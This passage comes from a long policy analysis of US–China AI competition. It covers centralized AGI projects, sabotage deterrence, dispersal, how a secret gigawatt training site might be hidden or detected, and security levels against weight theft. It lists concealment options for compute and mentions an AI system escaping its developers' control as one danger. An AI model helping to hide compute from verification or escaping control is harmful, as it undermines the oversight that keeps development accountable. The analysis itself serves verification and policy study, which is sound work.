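Aschenbrenner, by contrast, took comfort in 2024 from his belief that China's leaders had not yet understood what advanced AI would mean and so were not making their most extreme efforts. If he was right, they could do much more, and an American Manhattan Project would be among the things most likely to persuade them to do it. The case for consolidating is stronger if the Harrises are right, because it would then provoke little additional effort. Forethought does not fully agree with either view, but thinks China could still do considerably more. It could merge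 its own AI developers, try harder to steal weights, or slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.

The Harrises' plan would add to the provocation. The intelligence and special forces veterans they interviewed insisted that defense alone would fail, so the plan ties the project from the start to operations that disrupt Chinese AI projects. This is close to the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, except that one side is also trying to finish the race. The 2024 essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues more broadly that describing AI as a contest of national survival helps bring about the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner claims only to predict. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise thinks that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

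A larger lead could still be worth some provocation. Pooling the country's chips might speed up American work, and Forethought points out that a country far enough ahead can slow down later, when the systems become dangerous, without losing its lead. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel out the gain in speed, and a government that had built the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

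RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, presents eight scenarios. According to RAND's newsletter summary, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), centralized development strengthens the United States in "The New '90s" while others trail behind, and decentralized development strengthens its rivals, especially China, in "Cold War 2". These two scenarios illustrate what supporters of a single project hope for and fear, but not how likely either outcome is. If a centralized project's weights leaked to China, the result would probably look more like "Cold War 2".

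Forethought guesses, with little confidence, that centralizing AI development would do more harm than good, mainly because of the power it would give to whoever ran the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards such as required reports at set levels of compute, whistleblower protections, and a right for technical staff as well as leaders to call an emergency pause. Forethought doubts that a project would follow such rules once it was powerful enough to ignore them. Security makes this worse because secrets are safest with a small group, which leaves few outsiders who know enough to object.

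### What governments had done by late 2026

The United States had not merged its AI companies or pooled their chips by the end of 2026. The closest thing to a national project was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 amid comparisons with the Manhattan Project. It is run by the Department of Energy, which the Harrises thought would probably have to oversee a superintelligence project. But it aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. It also spreads its money over many teams, with 297 projects in the first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

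The budget is also far too small. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion. That is around 2% of what the Harrises expected cloud companies to spend in 2025 alone. Both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office.

In September 2026 the White House ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so a program's official title is no longer much evidence of its aims. The same day it announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force"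 led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge brings AI closer to the security agencies, as Aschenbrenner wanted, but it falls far short of creating one project with one staff.

Government ownership of AI companies has become a more popular idea, mostly for reasons unrelated to espionage. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take the technology away from oligarchs. Adam Thierer opposes government control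 of any kind in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government could own part of every leading company without changing how well they are secured.

China may be tightening security without merging its companies. The Harrises cite reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, made some employees hand in their passports, and that local officials warned off headhunters and screened potential investors. They also read a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure as a possible first step toward a national project, but an investment that large would fit equally well with helping several companies compete.

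## The case for dispersal and resilience

Several researchers at RAND think the United States should spread out its own AI capacity and keep enough of it in reserve to survive an attack, without threatening anyone else's AI capacity. Their approach differs from both MAIM, which would leave AI projects exposed to attack, and proposals for a single, very heavily guarded project.

### Why second place might be bearable

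Dispersal only makes sense if a country can survive being behind for a while. Mazarr thinks it can, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, involve too many interacting causes for even a very intelligent AI to master quickly. When AI makes a discovery, scientists still have to confirm it and factories have to turn it into something useful, which could take years. If he is right, no country will suddenly be able to dictate to the rest.

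Mazarr worries more about a growing series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen or an AI system that escapes its developers' control. He doesn't think the United States and China can fix these by attacking each other's data centers. He concedes that leaders who wrongly believe in a sudden leap might still strike.

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very capable AI is unlikely to make a first strike on well-positioned nuclear forces safe. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, and the defender can keep adding decoys. A nuclear power that fell behind in AI would still be extremely hard to conquer, and hard to coerce over anything it cared about deeply.

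Coming second may also have an economic advantage. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, is mainly about AI accidents and misuse, not foreign attacks. Jackson describes the race as a sprint followed by a marathon. The first country to build advanced AI wins the sprint, but it then has to live with AI systems that leak secrets, disrupt services and put people out of work. The long-run result depends on the benefit left after the damage. In his example, a runner-up that suffers 5% less damage than the winner eventually overtakes it.

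How long the runner-up takes to catch up depends heavily on how much damage AI does. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and that the winner has a three-year head start. If the winner suffers damage of 90 a year, it gains 10, while the runner-up suffers 5% less damage, or 85.5, and gains 14.5. The runner-up then catches up less than seven years after it starts. If the winner's damage is only 20 a year, the runner-up needs 240 years. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest if AI does nearly as much harm as good. The calculation also holds yearly benefits constant, an assumption that anyone who expects an intelligence recursion would reject.

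### What the government would do

Under Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, although he admits that such promises wouldn't achieve much alone. The United States would also gather more intelligence on rivals' AI progress, which he expects to become more important than intelligence on their armed forces. It would keep investing enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

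The most important part is resilience. For AI, this means hiding and dispersing parts of the industry, defending against missiles and hackers, and building backups. Mazarr wants the rest of society to prepare too, by greatly improving cybersecurity and practicing how to run essential services when some of their systems are down.

Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry, but their AGI Rideout strategy focuses more on weapons. They want the United States to be able to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons quickly, before those weapons tempt the rival into aggression. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and leave the government with as many options as possible afterwards. They say plainly that it is not a plan for winning the race or slowing it down.

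*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, lists the new bodies that the strategy would create, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The review finds it contradictory that Frelinger and Mueller criticize MAIM for assuming that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI, yet expect the intelligence center to notice dangerous uses of AI in time. The two tasks differ, since a new missile must eventually be built and tested, which others may be able to detect. A mistake would also matter less, because the response to a warning is to build a countermeasure, whereas under MAIM it could be an attack.

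ARI (2026) proposes a more immediate step, having the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. One of its reasons is that a handful of companies make the models everyone else builds on, so a flaw in one model can spread into a great deal of other software. Adding data centers doesn't fix this kind of concentration. Jackson also counts data centers as critical infrastructure, and he wants essential services to remain able to run without AI, even if the older methods cost more.

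### Why a resilient target is less tempting

The argument about deterrence can be written as a simple inequality. A rival has reason to attack a project if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the attack stops the project, L is the loss the rival expects if the project succeeds, and c is the full cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Dispersal and backups lower p, and being able to trace an attack to its author raises c. Promises of restraint are supposed to lower L. So is advice from Mueller, in his own chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that Washington avoid overselling AGI as a military game-changer. He notes that AI companies have strong incentives to do the opposite, because they need investors.

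Mazarr thinks MAIM is based on the wrong lesson from the Cold War, because it relies on striking first rather than surviving a strike. He would prefer each country to be able to absorb an attack and retaliate in several ways.

Mueller points out that this kind of deterrence fails when attacks cost little. Suppose L is 100. A missile strike that costs 20 is worthwhile only if it has more than a 20% chance of stopping the project, and spreading the project over many sites might well keep the chance below that. But a covert cyber operation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.5%, and few defenders could be confident of keeping hackers' chances below that. Dispersal should therefore deter bombing much better than tampering.

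RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, played only once, the two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. A promise of restraint doesn't change this if there is no penalty for breaking it. Resilience might, because it makes sabotage less likely to be worthwhile, though the promise itself would then contribute little. Later versions of the model add repeated play, in which a country that breaks its word may suffer for it in the next round.

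### Web services and training runs

The best recent evidence for dispersal comes from the Persian Gulf, where Iranian drones hit data centers on March 1, 2026. According to *Cloud to ground* (2026), an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, some computing went offline, but operators moved much of the work to other sites that already held copies of the data. The article concludes that the systems that kept running were the best distributed, not the most fortified. It describes no fortified data center that failed, so it is stronger evidence for distribution than against fortification.

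This evidence also comes from cloud services, and a frontier training run is much harder to move. A cloud service handles millions of separate requests, which any site with the right software and data can answer, but a training run is a single job, and the chips that survive an attack may not be able to continue it. Keeping a second gigawatt campus idle as a backup would also be extremely expensive.

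A country can disperse its AI development without splitting any one training run. If five companies are each training a model on their own campus, an attack on one campus leaves four runs going. The country loses some months of one company's work, and its other AI systems keep running. Mazarr could accept that loss, because he wants the United States to stay roughly level with its rivals, and a few months would not ruin that plan. A government that thinks a few months could decide the race will want to save the leading run in particular, and will find little reassurance in the Gulf attacks.

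Sites that share power lines or software can still fail together, so The Strategist suggests asking how independent those systems are, how many regions can take over a critical service, and how quickly they can do it.

### The costs

Most of the cost of resilience comes before any attack, whereas a threat to retaliate can rely on armed forces the United States already pays for. Mueller warns that duplicate facilities and tighter security could slow AI development, and that protecting only some weak points may achieve little because an attacker can target the others. Companies may resist if they don't see the need. Jackson describes a similar problem after the September 11 attacks, when researchers feared businesses would hesitate to invest in protection because their neighbors' failures could still harm them.

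*Analytical Evaluation Report* disputes the Rideout strategy's claim to be "relatively low-cost", given how much building and reorganization it involves. This criticism seems fair for new bunkers and backup campuses. But the United States already has some of the resilience the strategy seeks because, as Mueller notes, its AI industry is large and varied enough to be hard to attack effectively. Keeping an industry dispersed costs much less than gathering it on one campus and then spreading it out again.

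Keeping the weights at more sites also makes theft easier, which would be worse for a country that is relying on a long lead than for one that only wants to keep up. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and then copy what it can and try to make better use of it. In that case, sabotage would be against China's interests, and weak American security might make an attack less likely. But weights that are easy for China to steal may be easy for others too, and Mazarr is particularly worried about terrorists.

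### Whether an unstoppable project reassures anyone

Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, object that the threat of sabotage preserves a balance of power. If the United States made its AI projects impossible to stop, China would lose one of its main ways of preventing American domination.

The Cold War comparison also weakens Mazarr's argument. Missiles that could survive a first strike were reassuring because their main use was retaliation. An AI project that survives an attack can continue toward superintelligence, so Beijing might see it as more like the missile defenses limited by the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

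AI Futures' *AI 2040* recommends nearly the opposite of Mazarr's approach to protecting chips. In its scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction". They also make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The plan spreads knowledge but keeps compute vulnerable, so a government can favor dispersing either one without dispersing the other.

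Mueller accepts part of the objection, writing, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." But he thinks many resilience measures pose little or no threat to anyone. A backup data center can't be used to invade a country, and a better way of tracing cyberattacks is useful only to someone who has been attacked. He also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable on purpose, since the industry is very large and belongs to many private companies.

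*Analytical Evaluation Report* replies that Beijing might see the same measures as preparation for a breakout. Mueller's own account of reputation makes this plausible, because he expects foreign governments to focus on whatever fits their existing suspicions.

The timing of dispersal may matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a project is dangerous and will know for certain in a year. A dangerous project would do the rival 100 units of harm, and launching an attack would do it 20 units. An attack has a 50% chance of working while the project is concentrated, but only 10% once it is dispersed. The table compares each choice with never attacking.

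| State of the project | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting a year, then attacking only if worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated, with no plan to disperse | 5 | 15 |
| Concentrated, but dispersed within a year | 5 | 0 |
| Already dispersed | −15 | 0 |

If the project will stay concentrated, the rival does best to wait, because it can still attack next year if the project turns out to be dangerous. If the project is about to disperse, waiting means losing that chance, so the rival does best to attack immediately. Once the project has dispersed, attacking isn't worthwhile. Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right. Resilience is stabilizing once a country has it, but the period when a concentrated project is acquiring it could be the most dangerous. The United States can largely avoid that period by never concentrating its AI industry.

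A rival that could no longer stop a dispersed project might still fear it, depending on how well the rival's nuclear weapons still protected it. If Fearon is right, China could live with such a project, because it could still retaliate against any attempt to dominate it. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would only buy time to build more resilient ways of retaliating, and that a country without a comparable AI base would be too slow to use that time. If so, Mazarr's advice to stay roughly level in AI matters more than any of his recommendations for protecting data centers.

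## Whether a gigawatt-scale project could be hidden

A threat of sabotage deters a government only if its rival can detect the project, and a government racing in secret is betting that the rival can't. The rival may want to know whether a site exists, how much compute it holds, and what the chips are doing. Satellites are very good at finding a large campus and fairly good at estimating its compute, but they are nearly useless for learning what the chips are doing. That requires a spy, an employee who talks, or the owner's cooperation.

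### What shows from outside

Construction is usually the earliest sign. Cleared land shows up even in the free, low-resolution images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, and the campuses are large. Epoch AI measures the original Colossus site in Memphis at 0.39 square kilometers, Stargate Abilene at 3.5 and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana at 11. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), big campuses take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation. A rival therefore has many chances to notice a campus before any training starts there.

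Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling plant is the clearest sign of an AI data center. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look on the roof and around the walls for rectangular units with fans on top, in numbers that a warehouse would never need. These units stand out more on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a 10-megawatt AI site fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

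Some AI data centers have no obvious fans outside. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its own AI chips this way, although Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power. Heat is harder to disguise. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests that infrared and other sensors could detect a large computing site even if its builders had hidden it from view.

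The power supply is also visible, mainly as a substation, high-voltage lines and rows of backup diesel generators. Sometimes the load appears in public statistics. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that internet data services in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026. That is an average of about 920 megawatts, as much as one of the world's largest campuses uses. But Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects, so the total doesn't show whether any one of them is important, and a government that wanted secrecy could stop publishing it.

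A project could also generate its own power off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might be able to generate a lot of electricity covertly. A gigawatt would take several such reactors.

Chip purchases leave a separate but incomplete trail. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. Smuggling chips past export controls is easier than gathering them unseen in one building, but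 the wide range shows that outsiders track chips only loosely. Customs records also can't be used to track chips that a country makes for itself.

The people who work on a project could also expose it. A gigawatt campus needs thousands of builders, and its researchers have former colleagues who notice when they change jobs or stop publishing. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relied on people familiar with the plan and appeared while DeepSeek was still building the data center.

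American developers also have to file for permits, which local governments usually put online. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center in your town* warns residents that developers may describe the project only as a "technology campus" in these filings, but that the land, power lines and substation reveal more than the name. A secret government project would presumably not publish its permits, so a rival would have to rely on what it can collect without permission, which means satellites, trade data and spies. Surveillance aircraft need access to the airspace, and getting electricity records requires a cooperative utility or someone willing to steal them. Anyone can buy satellite images, and Iran has published some of a Stargate campus.

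### Measuring Huawei's campus at Horinger

To turn pictures into an estimate of compute, Epoch AI starts with the cooling equipment. It collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The electrical capacity of the computing hardware is then

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead,

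where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. On a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit stated. The method can also go badly wrong. When analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

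Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used the method on one of China's largest AI sites, an Inner Mongolia campus belonging to Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Two buildings in the west zone and two in the south have far more cooling towers, and the cooling on those four could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

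They then had to work out which buildings were running. One picture showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when a fan is spinning because a satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the site, also records cars parked outside one building. According to the log, land clearing began in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August 2026. The fourth should start in December.

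The log's figure for the three working buildings is 170 megawatts. This is well below three quarters of 286 megawatts, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks are in use, the rate reported for the district.

Satellite images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their number from Huawei's estimated sales, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100. The total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), or roughly 7% of Colossus 2's total.

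The top of that range is about four times the bottom, which is precise enough to show that Horinger is nowhere near the largest American campus, but not to enforce a limit of, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger was also never secret. Work began after an official ceremony, Huawei published documents about its servers, and a local government announced the completion of a building. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders can measure a site they already know about, but weak evidence that they would find a hidden one. The chip count would lose the most accuracy if a site were truly secret, because a building full of newer and more efficient chips could have the same cooling on its roof.

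### How large a secret site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data center must be to escape detection. They relied heavily on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all the smaller ones.

| Compute (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What an observer could see |
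|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant; difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a small building; mostly detectable unless someone hides them |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could stay secret if its builders deliberately concealed it. In 2025, 100,000 H100-equivalents were enough to train Grok 4. By August 2026 that was only about a tenth of what Colossus 2 held, so a government that hid a site of this size would be far behind a rival building in the open. A gigawatt campus is about 100 times larger than the size at which satellite detection begins to fail, and nothing in these estimates suggests that anyone could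 conceal one for long.

Koopmanschap and Barten also give a much looser upper bound, based on chips. After excluding chips whose owners a more thorough search could probably trace, they are left with about a million unaccounted for. A single hidden cluster could match Colossus 2 only if it contained nearly all of them.

The evidence is thin. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, there is little research on active concealment, and intelligence agencies may see more than the public does. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large, mostly American sites, but the gap means that no public list can rule out a secret site.

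Hiding a project will also get easier in one respect, because the same amount of compute will need less power. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If that continues for five years, a 10-megawatt site will hold about as much compute as a 100-megawatt site does now. This helps a secret project that only needs to reach some fixed, dangerous level of capability, but not one trying to catch up with open projects, which will benefit from the same chips.

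How long a site could stay hidden depends heavily on whether it has to be built. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of recognizing a secret campus in each month of a two-year build. The rival would then have about a 71% chance (1 − 0.95^24) of recognizing the campus before it opens. A project that moves into existing buildings avoids most of that risk.

The time a hidden project needs may also be shrinking. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models an agreement in which two countries pause frontier AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier if it cheated at the start of the pause. Two years into the pause it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have many more chips, so inspectors would have about half as long to notice. A shorter warning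 requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. Gan assumed the payoffs, so the exact dates mean little, but the shorter catch-up time follows from the growth in compute.

### Places to hide it

Building a data center underground hides the buildings, but the site still has to release its heat, and both the heat and the excavation are detectable. Scher and Thiergart caution, however, that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other projects. A government could therefore claim that it was digging a mine.

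An underwater data center would have cold water around it for cooling and would be harder to photograph than one on land. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that such a site could support training runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely difficult underwater. According to the paper, a mine or an excavated cavity would be much easier to maintain, but perhaps easier to detect once built.

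A smelter or steelworks already has a large power connection, so a government could fill one with chips without building new lines. The site's industrial use would explain the electricity it draws, but not the new cooling equipment. Smaller projects could be hidden among a larger number of sites with similar power use. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts.

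Another option is to split the project among many small sites, if a frontier model can be trained that way. A gigawatt would require about 100 sites of 10 megawatts each. They would blend in fairly well, since an earlier estimate put the number of data centers of at least that size worldwide between 335 and 1,325. But if each site had only a 2% chance of being recognized, a rival would have about an 87% chance of recognizing at least one. It could then use that site to look for the rest, perhaps by following shipments or shared staff.

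The best place to hide a secret AI project is probably a publicly known data center campus. A cloud company can run the project in its ordinary buildings, with its usual chips and cooling, and truthfully say that it serves customers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, worries about something similar on a smaller scale, that a declared data center might contain secret rooms of undeclared chips. A project on an ordinary cloud campus would not need a secret room. I therefore expect hidden purposes to be a bigger problem than hidden buildings.

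### What the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and their owner can switch them between jobs without moving anything. Outsiders may not even be able to tell who is using them. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a campus in Ulanqab has 221 megawatts of IT power, but says only that its chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

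Researchers are designing equipment that would let an inspector check what a cluster is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices on every data cable into and out of a cluster, which would record a short code, or hash, computed from everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the original data and confirm that it matches the code. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches a system that rival states could fit to existing data centers. Both require the owner to agree to the equipment, so neither helps a rival watching from outside.

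Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that MAIM's critical weakness is that the United States and China cannot observe each other's AI work well enough to know when to act. One might see the other stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and fail to act in time.

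He argues that chips, compute and data centers are poor measures of progress. New algorithms, model designs and better ways of learning from data may matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which required far less infrastructure than its American competitors and surprised senior officials in Washington.

Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, perhaps too fast for spies to report and leaders to respond. A government that suspects a breakthrough then has to choose between waiting for better information and attacking without it. Its rival knows this and may attack first.

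AI development is also scattered. Arnold counted at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, many with several sites. He thinks Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to the state. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI-assisted inspections will help once development is less centralized, but Arnold points out that the tools for such inspections don't exist yet.

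Finally, the spying could itself cause a crisis. An agent sent to check on a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival cannot tell which the agent was sent to do. Each side would tighten its secrecy in response, and might spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they did to Rehman and colleagues, that poor visibility makes conflict more likely in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. But a deterrent threat has to depend on what the rival does, and a state that can't tell whether its rival has complied can't reward it for complying. Poor visibility therefore weakens MAIM more than it weakens a policy such as Mazarr's, which requires less certainty about what a rival is doing.

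Arnold's point about scattered work applies less to a megaproject. Suppose a country has 100 large campuses and one of them is trying to build superintelligence. A rival's intelligence service recognizes that campus 90% of the time and wrongly accuses each of the others 5% of the time. It will accuse about six campuses on average, and only about 15% of its accusations will be right. If the country has pooled its chips so that only five campuses are large enough to be candidates, about 82% will be right. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how pooling chips makes a project easier to identify as well as easier to see, though it doesn't make the algorithms easier to detect.

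### The Manhattan Project and Iran's enrichment plants

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a huge program that stayed secret. It employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak, and its plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, included one of the largest buildings in the world. Germany and Japan never learned what the project's plants were for. German nuclear scientists held by the British at Farm Hall reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief.

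Much of this success depended on distance, since German aircraft could not photograph Tennessee and the first successful American spy satellite did not fly until 1960. Wartime censors also kept atomic research out of the newspapers, and most workers knew only their own small part of the job. Dividing up knowledge this way could still help an AI project, but the plants would be obvious to anyone with a satellite today.

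The Soviet Union learned a great deal about the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which he took as a sign that they were working on a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist there, passed on secrets independently. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

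Insiders gave the Soviets information that aerial photographs could not have shown. They were unusually willing to do so because several were committed communists or sympathizers and the Soviet Union was then an ally. A rival may not find such people in every AI lab. But the Americans did not identify Fuchs as a spy until 1949, and a government running a secret AI project could also believe for years that its rival knew nothing about it.

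Iran's enrichment plants are a closer comparison, because Iran built them in the age of satellites. An exiled opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in August 2002, while Iran was still building it, and international inspectors visited the following February. Iran built a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran disclosed the site to the International Atomic Energy Agency in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been watching it. Fordow began enriching uranium more than two years later.

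Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow was discovered even though it was buried and far easier to hide than a gigawatt AI campus. Iran designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, which need a few megawatts at most, so a gigawatt campus would have to get rid of hundreds of times as much heat. But Fordow may overstate the chance of detection, because several capable intelligence services already suspected Iran, and any secret sites that were never found are missing from the record. China and the United States are also much larger than Iran, and a project there could go unnoticed among a great deal of ordinary construction.

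Discovery also did not settle what the plants were for. Inspectors could measure how far Iran had enriched its uranium, but governments disagreed for years about whether it intended to build a bomb. A rival looking at an AI campus would face the same uncertainty about its purpose, without any such measurements.

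## Whether concentration makes theft and covert sabotage easier

A rival that can't tell from outside what an AI campus is doing has to get a person or software inside to find out. The same access could let the rival copy the model or covertly sabotage the work. Concentrating a country's AI development in one project leaves fewer places to break into, but makes each successful break-in more valuable. Which effect is larger depends on how the rival gets in.

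### Five levels of security

The usual scale for security against weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Each level is the security needed to stop a more capable class of attacker, and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
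|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
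| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

The same intelligence agency can appear in both of the last two rows, because it might run more than a hundred standard operations a year but give top priority to only a handful. A country's only frontier AI project would be an obvious candidate for top priority, so merging several companies into one project probably raises the security level needed from SL4 to SL5.

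RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The scale covers only theft, so a company could protect its weights very well and still be easy to sabotage.

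### Where developers stood in 2026

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below it. The difference matters because a company below SL3 may be open to criminals and its own staff as well as to foreign governments.

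The cross-industry SL5 Task Force published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its goal is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and chips with better built-in protection.

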